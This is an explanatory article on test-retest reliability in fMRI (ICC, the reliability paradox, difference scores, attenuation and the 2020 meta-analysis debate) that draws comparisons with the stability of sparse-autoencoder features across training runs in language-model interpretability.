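# Test-retest reliability in fMRI and the stability of interpretability findings across training runs

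## What brain scans and sparse autoencoders measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygenation. Researchers have used it since the early 1990s to find which parts of the brain respond during a task, and later to study how brains differ between people. Mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, studies the internal workings of artificial neural networks such as the language models behind chatbots. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a larger network's internal activity as a sum of a few recurring patterns. Researchers hope people can recognise what each pattern stands for.

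Neither brain scans nor sparse autoencoders produce exactly the same result every time. In brain imaging, test-retest reliability means how consistently a measure ranks or scores the same people on a second occasion. Interpretability researchers more often write about the stability of a finding. How similar the two problems are depends on what each method measures and what changes between measurements.

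### The fMRI signal

Active neurons use more energy, and blood flow to the area rises in response. The extra blood brings more oxygen than the neurons consume. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen, so the surplus changes the image the scanner records. This change is the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

The fMRI signal is slow and faint. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares, Magalhães and colleagues, 2016) describes a response that peaks five to six seconds after a stimulus, returns to baseline at about twelve seconds, dips slightly below it and settles after 25 to 30 seconds. The signal changes by around 1% of the baseline or less. The scanner records it separately in each voxel, a cube of tissue typically about three millimetres on a side, and takes two or three seconds to scan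 the whole brain.

Since the signal comes from blood, researchers have to infer what the neurons are doing, and they assume that blood flow rises by more than oxygen use does. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) use a standard model of the response to show that if oxygen use rose by 23% and blood flow by only about 5%, the BOLD signal would fall by 1.3%, even though the tissue was working harder. Researchers who read a BOLD response as a direct record of neural activity could therefore be wrong even if the response were perfectly repeatable.

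The raw level of the signal means little by itself, so task fMRI compares conditions. In the simplest design, a volunteer alternates between blocks of one condition and blocks of a control condition, each commonly 15 to 30 seconds long. Software then works out what the signal in a voxel would look like if the voxel responded to each condition, allowing for the slow rise and fall of blood flow, and fits those predictions to the recording:

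y(t) = β_A x_A(t) + β_B x_B(t) + confounds + noise

Here y(t) is the signal in one voxel at time t, x_A and x_B are the predicted responses to the two conditions, and the confounds include head movement. The two β values estimate how strongly the voxel responded to each condition. The task contrast is their difference, β_A − β_B.

In a common example, people see emotional faces in one condition and geometric shapes in the other. *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) also uses this example. The contrast is positive in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that takes part in emotional responses, which means it responds more to the faces than to the shapes. Both conditions involve looking at pictures, so the subtraction should remove the response to seeing anything at all and leave the part specific to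 faces.

An fMRI contrast depends on the control condition as well as the condition of interest. *Impact of analytic decisions on test–retest reliability of individual and group estimates* (Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack, 2024) uses the monetary incentive delay task, in which a cue tells people how much money they stand to win. From the response to this cue, a researcher can subtract either the response to a neutral cue, with no money at stake, or an "implicit baseline" such as the rest periods within the task. The two contrasts are different measures, even though they come from the same scan, and one may be more repeatable than the other.

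A whole-brain analysis tests more than 100,000 voxels at once, which makes false positives likely. Many studies therefore focus on a region of interest, a part of the brain that researchers choose based on their hypothesis. They can define the region by anatomy and average over, for instance, every voxel in the amygdala. *Introducing Alternative-Based Thresholding for Defining Functional Regions of Interest in fMRI* points out that parts of an anatomical region may function differently. Researchers can instead define the region by activity, as Elliott and colleagues do by placing a sphere around the voxel where the group's response peaks.

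Resting-state functional connectivity is measured without a task. The volunteer lies in the scanner, often looking at a cross, while the BOLD signal fluctuates slowly and spontaneously. Signals from regions in the same functional network tend to rise and fall together. *A connectome-based neural correlate of pediatric ADHD hyperactivity–impulsivity symptoms* divides the brain into 80 regions, averages the signal over the voxels in each, and calculates the correlation between every pair of regions. This gives each child in the study an 80 × 80 table with 3,160 distinct correlations. Finer divisions produce far more correlations. For example, the 333 regions in *The Philadelphia Theta Burst Project* make over 55,000 pairs.

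### Group maps and individual scores

Researchers can average contrasts and correlations across people to make a group map, which shows where the average differs from zero. They can also treat each person's value, such as the faces-minus-shapes contrast in the amygdala, as an individual score and compare it with other people's scores.

Researchers first used task fMRI to map the average brain response of a group, and later to measure differences between individuals. Elliott and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the change. Because threatening pictures activate the amygdala, it seemed reasonable to expect that people with a larger amygdala response would be more sensitive to threat, and perhaps more prone to anxiety. But the tasks' designers had optimised them to produce a strong response in nearly everyone, and a task can only measure individual differences well if people's responses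 differ consistently from one session to the next.

Suppose twenty people all have true responses between 0.9 and 1.1, and each person's measured value typically shifts by 0.2 from one day to the next. The group average will barely move, but their ranking will be mostly chance. Psychologists call this the "reliability paradox", which *Clarifying the reliability paradox* describes as the tendency of tasks with robust group effects to have poor test-retest reliability. The usual measure of reliability in fMRI is the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between people.

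### Activations, training runs and checkpoints

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A researcher with access to the model can read all of these activations exactly. The activations a text produces depend on the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), so they may have little idea what its activations represent.

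A training run starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at each step, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in the run, such as the starting weights and the order in which the training text arrives. A second run with a new seed yields a model of the same design, trained on the same data, with different weights. (Brain imagers also use "seed" for the starting region in some connectivity analyses, which has nothing to do with this.)

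A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in a training run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), for example, provides checkpoints for models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. Every run lasts 143,000 steps and has 154 checkpoints: one before training begins, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps.

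### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron here is a single number in the list of activations. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, so a label that fits one of those concepts will be wrong for the rest.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three concepts by giving each its own direction in the plane, at 120 degrees to the other two. When one concept is present, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5, so a rule that discards negative values identifies the right concept. When two concepts occur together, their readings drop to 0.5, and when all three do, all three readings are 0. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present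 at once. Each neuron also has a nonzero value for at least two of the three concepts.

A neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) notes that this can happen incidentally, and that neurons in a network with random weights may also be polysemantic. Still, if concepts correspond to directions, it makes sense to search for directions instead of examining neurons one by one.

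### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE conducts that search. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it takes one vector of activations, h, and computes:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which turns h into a longer list z. The function σ makes most of the entries zero and none of them negative. The second line is the decoder, which approximately rebuilds h from the nonzero entries. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, so the reconstruction ĥ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant, b_dec. A feature is one entry in the SAE's list, with its direction and its activation strength z_i. The number of features is the dictionary size. In their main set-up, Gerasimov and colleagues use an SAE with 16,384 features and allow at most 64 of them in the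 reconstruction of each activation vector from the seventh layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

The language model stays frozen while the SAE trains. Training adjusts the SAE's own weights to reduce a loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · (sparsity penalty on z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and α sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The loss has no term for meaning, so a person or another language model labels a feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

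The older way of making z sparse combines the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of all the activations. Developers would prefer to penalise the number of active features directly, but a count is hard to optimise, so they use L1 as a stand-in. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) observes that L1 shrinks activations towards zero, including those of features that ought to be strongly active. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) describes a loophole in the penalty. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction cuts the penalty in half without changing the reconstruction. Developers prevent this by holding each direction at length one.

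TopK keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. ReLU also removes any of the k values that are negative, which is why *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives k as the maximum number of active features. TopK sets the same limit for a comma as for a dense technical term. Two later variants relax this limit. BatchTopK applies the cut across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, but developers then cannot set the number of active features in advance.

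The order of the features is arbitrary under any of these rules. Feature 12 in one SAE has no special relation to feature 12 in another, so researchers who compare two SAEs must first match features by the similarity of their directions.

Features describe what a model represents at one place. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour, such as continuing a repeated phrase. The components may be neurons, SAE features or attention heads, which move information between tokens in a language model. To test whether a proposed circuit is correct, researchers switch components off, or swap in activations from a different prompt, and check whether the behaviour changes as it should if the proposed circuit is correct (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

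### What "doing it again" means

At least seven procedures count as repeating a study in these two fields. They hold different things constant.

| Repeat | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rescanning a person | The person, the task and the analysis | Is the score a lasting property of the person, or of the day? |
| Drawing new people | The task and the analysis | Does the result hold in the population, or only in the first sample? |
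| Retraining the SAE with a new seed | The frozen model, its activations and the SAE's settings | Do the activations settle which features the SAE learns, or does its random start matter? |
| Resampling prompts | The model and the method | Does the finding hold for the behaviour in general, or only for the first set of prompts? |
| Changing the dictionary size | The frozen model and its activations | Do the same features appear at every level of detail? |
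| Moving to another checkpoint | The training run | Does the finding last as the model goes on learning? |
| Retraining the model with a new seed | The model's design, its data and its training settings | Do models of this kind generally learn this, or did one run happen to? |

A failure to repeat means something different in each row. People who return to the scanner may be tired or used to the pictures, so a changed score mixes measurement error with real change in the person. A frozen model stays the same, so a researcher can give two SAEs identical activations, and any difference between their features must come from the training of the SAEs. Comparing checkpoints is more like rescanning a volunteer, or even studying child development, because the weights have changed. If a feature disappears between two checkpoints, the model may really have stopped using it.

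Resampling prompts is like recruiting new participants in an fMRI study. Both reveal sampling variability, which is how much a result changes only because of who or what was in the sample. Changing a sparse autoencoder's dictionary size is more like choosing a different contrast or region of interest, because both change how the result is measured.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats explanations of neural networks as statistical estimates, separates two causes of disagreement, estimation error and non-identifiability. Estimation error is variation from seeds, datasets and settings, and standard statistical practice can deal with it. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the system equally well. For example, two SAEs might reconstruct the same activations with equal accuracy from different lists of features, and training a third may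 produce yet another list.

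## How reliability is calculated and what low reliability costs

The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes in several versions. Elliott and colleagues use one called ICC(3,1), which is common in task fMRI:

ICC(3,1) = (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1) × EMS)

Here k is the number of sessions, normally two. BMS, the between-subjects mean square, measures how much people's scores differ from one another. EMS, the error mean square, measures how unevenly people's scores change from one session to the next. With two sessions, BMS is twice the variance of people's average scores, and EMS is half the variance of their changes. If everybody's score rises by one point, the changes do not vary and EMS is zero.

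People's averages contain some error too, so BMS would be above zero even if nobody truly differed from anybody else. Subtracting EMS removes this part. What remains is an estimate of the lasting differences between people as a share of the total:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

A value near 1 means that people keep nearly the same positions relative to one another on both scans. A value of zero or below means that the first scan can't be used to predict who will score high on the second.

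Fournier, Chase and colleagues (2014), in *Model Specification and the Reliability of fMRI Results*, list the usual labels for reliability: poor below .40, fair from .40, good from .60 and excellent from .75. Brain imaging researchers borrowed these bands from Cicchetti and Sparrow, who proposed them in 1981 for checking whether raters agree when they assess people's everyday skills. fMRI has no minimum standard of its own. Elliott and colleagues cite stricter cutoffs of .8 for clinical use and .9 for interpreting one person's score.

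### Four people scanned twice

Suppose a researcher scans two groups of four people, and each person comes back for a second scan.

| Person | Varied group: scan 1, scan 2 | Average | Similar group: scan 1, scan 2 | Average | Change (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4 | 3.0 | 2.5, 4.5 | 3.5 | +2 |
| 2 | 4, 3 | 3.5 | 4.5, 3.5 | 4.0 | −1 |
| 3 | 5, 7 | 6.0 | 4.5, 6.5 | 5.5 | +2 |
| 4 | 7, 6 | 6.5 | 6.5, 5.5 | 6.0 | −1 |

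In the varied group, the four averages have a variance of 3.08, so BMS is 6.17. The changes have a variance of 3, so EMS is 1.5. The ICC is (6.17 − 1.5) / (6.17 + 1.5) = .61, which is just inside the "good" band.

The people in the similar group change by exactly the same amounts, so EMS is still 1.5. But their averages are closer together, so BMS falls to 2.83 and the ICC is 1.33 / 4.33 = .31, which is "poor". The ICC has halved only because the people are more alike. The measurement is no noisier, and the group mean is still 4.75.

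An ICC therefore describes a measure's reliability in a particular population. *Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) gives the example of university students, who are more alike than people their age in general. The same test can be less reliable among students even if it measures each of them just as precisely.

ICC(3,1) is also unaffected by any change that everyone shares. If all four people in the varied group had grown used to the pictures by their second visit and scored three points lower on that visit than the table shows, the ICC would still be .61. Elliott and colleagues chose this version partly because people do get used to the stimuli. Other versions add the variance between sessions to the denominator, so they measure whether the scores agree, not only whether people keep their relative positions. With the three-point drop, one such version gives .35. Two studies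 can therefore report different ICCs for similar data, and readers need to know which version each one used.

Four people are too few for a trustworthy ICC, and even samples of ordinary size leave a lot of uncertainty. In an experiment described below, an ICC of .40 from 47 students has a 95% confidence interval from .12 to .61, which spans poor to good reliability. Elliott and colleagues say that correlations begin to stabilise at around 150 people.

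### The reliability paradox

The similar group has the lower ICC but gives stronger evidence of a group effect. Both groups average 4.5 at the first scan, but the t-statistic, which is the mean divided by its standard error, is 4.3 in the varied group and 5.5 in the similar one. Larger differences between people raise the ICC, but they also raise the standard error and so lower the t-statistic.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, showed how much this matters for real tasks. They gave seven well-known psychological tasks to three groups of undergraduates, 154 people in all, and repeated them about three weeks later. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a printed word and slow down if the word spells a different colour. A large replication project had found this effect in every attempt, but the effect's ICC was .60 in one group and .66 in another. In the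 flanker task, people report the direction of an arrow surrounded by arrows that point the same way or the opposite way. The slowing caused by opposing arrows had ICCs of .40 and .57. People also recognise a large letter faster than the small letters that make it up. That effect was about the same size in both sessions, but its ICC was zero.

An impulsivity questionnaire, which psychologists had designed to tell people apart, gave ICCs between .70 and .91 in the same groups of students, so the students were not the cause of the tasks' low reliability. Hedge and colleagues think the cause is that experimenters keep tasks that work on nearly everyone, as the designers of fMRI tasks did, and such tasks leave little variation between people. Elliott and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Fröhner, Teckentrup, Smolka and Kroemer on how a reliable group effect can arise from unreliable individual measurements.

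Krajcsi argues that this is not strictly a paradox. The power of a test on the group mean depends on the sum of true variance and error variance, whereas reliability depends on their ratio. For example, suppose one measure has a true variance of 3 and an error variance of 1, and another has the reverse. Both have a total variance of 4, so if the average effect is the same size, a researcher needs equally many people to detect it with either measure. However, the first measure has an ICC of .75 and the second has an ICC of .25. A strong group effect is therefore compatible with any level of reliability.

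Krajcsi thinks it is still an open question whether strong effects are usually unreliable. The studies that found low reliability mostly chose tasks scored by subtracting one condition from another, which itself lowers reliability. Some tasks can also be made more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023) describes a flanker task and a combined task that were redesigned to make people process the conflicting information. Each measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials.

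### Why a difference is less reliable than its parts

A task contrast in fMRI is a difference score. People with a strong signal in one condition usually have a strong signal in the other. The subtraction removes what the two conditions share, including most of the lasting differences between people. The errors in the two conditions are unrelated, so their variances add.

If the two conditions have equal variance, then:

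reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the conditions − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

If two conditions each have a reliability of .80 and are uncorrelated, the difference between them also has a reliability of .80. If they correlate at .60, the difference's reliability falls to .50, and at .75 it falls to .20.

Infantolino, Luking and colleagues (2018), in *Robust is not necessarily reliable*, found an extreme case in the task that compares emotional faces with shapes. They scanned 139 girls aged 8 to 14, split each girl's blocks in half and checked whether the halves agreed. This measure, called split-half reliability, needs only one session. The amygdala responded more to faces than to shapes in both halves, with t-values above 12. Measured against the implicit baseline, its response had a reliability of .97 for faces and .95 for shapes, but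 the difference between the two responses had a reliability of −.06.

The difference between the responses to faces and shapes was unreliable because the two responses correlated at .97 across the girls. That is as high as the reliability of either response, so the numerator of the formula is about zero. Nearly every girl responded more to faces, but the size of her difference in one half of the task did not predict its size in the other.

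Some contrasts are more reliable. In a largely overlapping sample, the same research group measured how the striatum, a region involved in reward, responded to winning and losing money. The two responses correlated at only .36 to .55, and the difference between them had a reliability of about a third, which is still poor but well above zero.

The same thing happens with reaction times. In one of Hedge and colleagues' groups, the flanker task had an ICC of .74 when the surrounding arrows agreed with the central one and .66 when they opposed it, but the difference between the two had an ICC of .40. The typical error in a person's score was 24 milliseconds in the first condition, 32 in the second and only 15 for the difference. Subtracting reduced the error, but it reduced the variation between people even more. It lowered the reliability of error rates less in this task, because people make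 few mistakes when the arrows agree and subtracting those mistakes removes little of the variation between people.

### What unreliable measures do to correlations

When researchers correlate individual scores with something else, such as anxiety or memory, error in either measure weakens the correlation they see. The attenuation formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in the early twentieth century, gives the expected size of the effect:

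observed r = true r × √(ICC of measure 1 × ICC of measure 2)

Suppose the true correlation between a brain response and a trait is .3, and the trait measure is perfectly reliable. If the brain measure has an ICC of .397, the average in Elliott and colleagues' meta-analysis of task fMRI, the observed correlation should be about .19, which is .3 multiplied by the square root of .397 (.63). Even if the brain response and the trait were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would be only about .63.

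A weaker correlation takes more people to detect. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* gives a standard formula for the number needed to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level:

N = 3 + (2.80 / atanh(observed r))²

The function atanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, barely changes a small correlation. Detecting an observed r of .19 takes about 215 people, compared with 85 if both measures were perfectly reliable. The table gives results from the two formulas, with numbers of people rounded to the nearest five.

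| True r | ICC of brain measure | ICC of trait measure | Observed r | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .3 | 1 | 1 | .30 | 85 |
| .3 | .397 | 1 | .19 | 215 |
| .3 | .397 | .6 | .15 | 365 |
| .1 | 1 | 1 | .10 | 785 |
| .1 | .397 | 1 | .06 | 1,975 |
| .1 | .397 | .6 | .05 | 3,295 |

As a rule of thumb, halving the reliability of either measure doubles the number of people needed. Elliott and colleagues regard .3 as about the largest true brain–behaviour correlation that had replicated when they wrote, and .1 as a common size for a small effect in psychology. Detecting a correlation of .1 takes about 2,000 people even with a perfect trait measure, while the median sample size in fMRI studies was 28.5.

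Traits are never measured perfectly either. *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions* (2024) used data from 5,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, to predict behaviour from brain scans. Only highly reliable behavioural measures benefited fully from increasing the sample from hundreds of people to thousands. A larger sample makes the estimated correlation more precise, but it doesn't correct the weakening caused by measurement noise.

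Researchers can rearrange the attenuation formula to estimate the true correlation, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. When Hedge and colleagues did this for two tests of the ability to stop an action, a correlation of .52 became .90. They offer such figures only as illustrations, because the reliabilities in the formula are uncertain estimates.

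The formula describes the average result, but a single noisy study can overestimate the correlation. If journals mainly publish significant correlations, the published ones will tend to be those that chance has inflated. Low reliability can then make published effects too large, even though it makes the typical observed effect too small.

Low reliability also weakens comparisons between groups of people. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* quotes several papers which claim that it does no harm when researchers compare groups such as patients and healthy volunteers, and argues that they confuse two kinds of group effect. A difference between conditions within one group is easier to detect when people are alike, but a difference between patients and volunteers is a difference between people, so low reliability shrinks it. When group membership is certain, the observed standardised difference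 equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the ICC. With an ICC of .397, a true difference of half a standard deviation would appear as about a third of a standard deviation, and the number of people needed to detect it would rise from about 125 to about 315.

### What the coefficient leaves open

A low ICC does not show how much of the instability is noise and how much is real change in people. Belanger, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task*, used a game in which people collect or reject shells while the background shows pictures they have learned to associate with winning or losing money. The score is the number of extra errors people make when the background conflicts with the right choice. Within a session, the two halves of the data correlated at .92 or more. After three weeks, in a sample that included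 people with alcohol dependence, the ICC was .53. The game seems to measure behaviour well within a session, so much of the instability over three weeks may be real change.

Hedge and colleagues, by contrast, found that for most of their tasks, scores from two halves of one session agreed little better than scores from sessions three weeks apart. If the students had simply changed over the three weeks, the halves should have agreed well. It is more likely that the differences between students were too small relative to the measurement noise.

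The choice of analysis can also lower an ICC. Fournier and colleagues scanned 46 people twice, six months apart, while they watched faces change expression. On the same scans, a model with a more flexible blood-flow response and corrections for physiological noise raised the ICC in the visual cortex from .31 to .45.

A high ICC shows that a measure picks up something lasting about people, but this may not be what the researcher meant to measure. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. *Optimizing network neuroscience computation of individual differences in human spontaneous brain activity* (2023) calls validity the final goal and notes that it is harder to examine directly than reliability.

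Head movement distorts fMRI signals, and some people move more than others. *Longitudinal test-retest neuroimaging data from healthy young adults in southwest China* (2017) reports on volunteers who had up to three resting scans within three and a half years. How much they moved was correlated between scans, at .49 to .67. A connectivity measure distorted by movement could therefore be repeatable partly because of the distortion. If people who move more also differed in the trait under study, the distortion would make the measure correlate with the trait as well. To detect this, *Motion impact score for detecting spurious brain-behavior associations* (2025) splits each person's scan into a high-motion half and a low-motion half. A trait such as intelligence stays the same during a scan, so if its link with connectivity differs between the halves, movement is affecting the result.

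Raising a measure's reliability can make it less valid. Infantolino and colleagues point out that researchers could drop the subtraction and use the response to faces alone, which has a reliability of .97. But the girls rank in almost the same order on their response to shapes, so neither response seems to measure emotional reactivity in particular. Hedge and colleagues worry similarly about raw reaction times, which correlate with general intelligence. A researcher who stopped subtracting the baseline might find stronger correlations between tasks but learn nothing about the process each task was meant to isolate. Demidenko and colleagues found the same trade-off in the monetary incentive delay task, where the choice of contrast improved reliability but made the result harder to interpret.

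In *Internal reliability of blame-related functional MRI measures in major depressive disorder*, Fennema, O'Daly and colleagues looked for a brain measure related to self-blame that could predict whether depression would return. They tested their measures for both reliability and the ability to predict recurrence. Simple measures were more reliable than complex ones, but the simple connectivity measures did not predict recurrence.

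## What happened when people were scanned twice

In 2010 Craig Bennett and Michael Miller reviewed 63 studies of whether fMRI results repeat. Discover magazine's *Can We Rely on fMRI?* reports that the strength of activity had a mean ICC of .50. Bennett and Miller also looked at whether the same places were active in both scans, using the Dice overlap. This is twice the number of voxels active in both scans, divided by the sum of the active voxels in each. If 100 voxels are active in each scan and 48 are active in both, the overlap is .48, which is about the average they found.

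We can't infer much about any one kind of experiment from an average over all of them, as Discover points out. Bennett and Miller describe a case in which another ten or fifteen minutes of scanning raised the ICC from .26 to .58. The choice of tasks matters too. According to *Neural responses to children's faces*, some of the studies behind the .50 looked at very basic processes such as movement, which probably raised the average.

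### The 2020 meta-analysis

Elliott and colleagues searched for every peer-reviewed article up to April 2019 that gave ICCs for the activity of brain regions during a task. Their search returned 1,170 articles, of which 56 qualified. These reported 90 experiments using 66 different tasks, with just over 1,000 participants and 1,146 ICCs.

In 77 of the experiments, the researchers reported every ICC they calculated. The mean was .397, with a 95% confidence interval from .330 to .460. Of these values, 56% were poor, 24% were fair and only 20% were good or excellent. In the other 13 experiments, the researchers reported only the ICCs that were statistically significant or above some minimum. The mean for those experiments was .705.

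Chance can produce much of that gap. The median experiment in the first group had 17 people, and in a sample that small, a measure with a true ICC of .40 can come out anywhere from about −.1 to .7. When researchers publish only their high values, those values are partly due to chance.

Regions in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, had ICCs about .26 higher than deeper regions. This is a problem for research on emotion and reward, which relies heavily on measurements of two deep structures, the amygdala and the striatum. Elliott and colleagues found no evidence that the type of task, its length or the time between scans affected reliability.

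The meta-analysis combined studies that used old and new scanners and many styles of analysis, so better equipment might have given better results. To check, Elliott and colleagues analysed two recent datasets with up-to-date methods. The Human Connectome Project has scanned about 1,200 young adults, 45 of whom repeated the whole protocol. The Dunedin Study has followed about 1,000 people born in one New Zealand city in 1972 and 1973, 20 of whom came back for a second scan at age 45. The two projects used 11 tasks in total, each meant to activate a particular target region.

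| | Human Connectome Project | Dunedin Study |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned twice | 45 | 20 |
| Average time between scans | 140 days | 79 days |
| Number of tasks | 7 | 4 |
| Mean ICC, target region | .251 | .309 |
| Mean ICC, regions targeted by other tasks | .239 | .193 |
| Mean ICC, sphere around the group's peak | .381 | .325 |
| Mean ICC, thickness of cortical regions | .886 | .846 |
| Mean ICC, surface area of cortical regions | .937 | .942 |
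| Mean ICC, volume of deep structures | .903 | .931 |

All 11 tasks activated their target regions in the group as a whole, but individual scores in those regions were no more reliable than scores in regions the task did not target. The most reliable target region, for a language task, reached .485, which is below the "good" band. Defining regions by the group's peak activity raised reliability somewhat in the Connectome data, where a movement task reached .550.

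The last three rows of the table come from structural scans of the same people, which measure the size and shape of the brain. The high ICCs in these rows make it unlikely that the scanners or the volunteers caused the low reliability of the task scores. Elliott and colleagues think the new averages may be lower than .397 because they registered their analysis plan in advance. Researchers without such a plan can, even unintentionally, choose the analysis that gives the most attractive numbers.

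Neither dataset is large enough to give a precise ICC for any single task, and Elliott and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about specific ones. Later work supports the overall result, though. *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* reports an average ICC of .33 for a task in which people weigh rewards against unpleasant outcomes. The paper still rejects the idea that a region's activity can never be reliable, because researchers can refine a task as they would any other measuring instrument. For example, the part of the task that delivered rewards was the least reliable, and the paper advises other researchers to use the decision or outcome phases instead.

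### Patterns instead of regions

The main objection came from Kragel, Han and colleagues (2021), in *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*. They argued that small samples, the choice of tasks and outdated region-based measures had made task fMRI look less reliable than it is. A newer kind of measure uses machine learning to weight many voxels across the brain, and a person's score is the weighted sum of the voxels' activity. In eight studies of pain and a study in which more than 300 people looked at emotional images, such scores had ICCs above .75 over short intervals.

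Kragel and colleagues also questioned whether every use of fMRI needs stable differences between people. A doctor might only want to know whether a patient is in pain during the scan. That requires a measure that consistently indicates when a mental state or event is present, which they call task reliability. They reanalysed the Connectome data that had produced the average of .251 and found excellent task reliability over about four months.

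In their reply, Elliott's group agreed that no single number can describe all of task fMRI. But they pointed out that the activity of single regions was not an outdated measure. About half of the ICCs in their meta-analysis were published in the previous five years, and several of the largest brain imaging projects included tasks designed to activate particular regions.

Their second point was that an effect within each person does not show that differences between people are stable. One of Kragel's examples was such an effect: a set of machine-learning weights that predicted, in new samples of people, whether someone was looking at faces or shapes. When people look at faces and shapes, the amygdala responds consistently in a group, but individual scores are unreliable.

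Kragel's group gave Covid tests as an example of a useful test that does not need high test-retest reliability, because an infected person recovers. Elliott's group replied that a Covid test needs high reliability over the right period, since it should keep giving positive results until the infection is gone. They added that by "biomarker" they had meant a lasting trait that could predict illness years ahead, and that they should have said so more clearly.

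Both sides can therefore be right about the Connectome data. A scan may clearly show what a person is doing and still be a poor guide to how that person differs from others. The pain scores are a more direct challenge because Kragel's group reported high ICCs for them, and ICCs depend on differences between people.

Han, Ashar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*, examined one of these scores in detail. The signature is a fixed set of voxel weights that an earlier study trained to predict how much pain people reported when a device heated their skin. Han and colleagues applied it unchanged to new data. This matters because weights tested on the same people they were fitted to would look better than they are.

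| Time between measurements | People | Painful trials per person | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 295, in eight studies | 69.5 on average | .84 |
| Five days | 29 | 30 | .74 |
| One month | 40 | 5 | .46 |

The ICC falls as the interval grows, but so does the number of trials. A standard formula, known as Spearman–Brown, predicts how reliability changes when a researcher collects k times as much data:

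new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Cutting the number of trials to five should lower the ICC from .84 to between .27 and .43, depending on whether the 69.5 trials are counted together or split between the two measurements. The ICC after a month was slightly above that range, so having fewer trials could explain the whole drop. The comparison is rough because the one-month group had chronic back pain and felt pressure on a thumbnail, whereas most of the others were healthy people who felt heat. Han and colleagues conclude that excellent reliability requires at least 60 trials.

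The .84 is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from comparing measurements within a single scanning session. Anything that lasted for the session, such as the person's mood or head position, would have made the scores agree. The five-day result is a better test of a lasting trait, but it included only 29 people.

A pain signature can be reliable without showing who feels the most pain. Han and colleagues found that the signature very closely tracked changes in a person's pain reports (a standardised effect of 1.45), but was only moderately related to differences between people's reports (0.49). They conclude that it cannot replace asking people how much something hurts, though it may be useful for studying the body's response to pain and for testing treatments.

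### Scanning a few people many times

Some researchers try to separate measurement error from real change by scanning a few people for hours each, an approach called precision imaging.

In *A precision neuroscience approach to estimating reliability of neural responses*, Flournoy, Bryce and colleagues (2023) scanned 30 girls aged 15 to 17 once a month for ten months. In each scan the girls watched fearful and calm faces for a few minutes. The girls' ranking by strength of neural response was unstable from month to month, as expected from the meta-analysis. Their responses were more consistent within a single session. Changes from session to session within the same girl accounted for almost half of the variance in individual voxels' responses.

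Some of this variation coincided with monthly changes in the girls' mood, sleep or exposure to stressful events. Flournoy and colleagues therefore suggest that the response to emotional faces may be more like a state than a trait. They describe these associations as suggestive and the consistency within sessions as modest. They also deliberately recruited girls of similar age to limit the differences between people, which alone would lower the ICC.

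Elliott's group found no sign in their meta-analysis that longer gaps between scans gave lower ICCs. This is puzzling if people's responses really change over time. A changing state helps to explain it, because a response that depends on how somebody slept last night would change about as much in a week as in a year. Few studies had scanned people only days apart, so there was little evidence either way.

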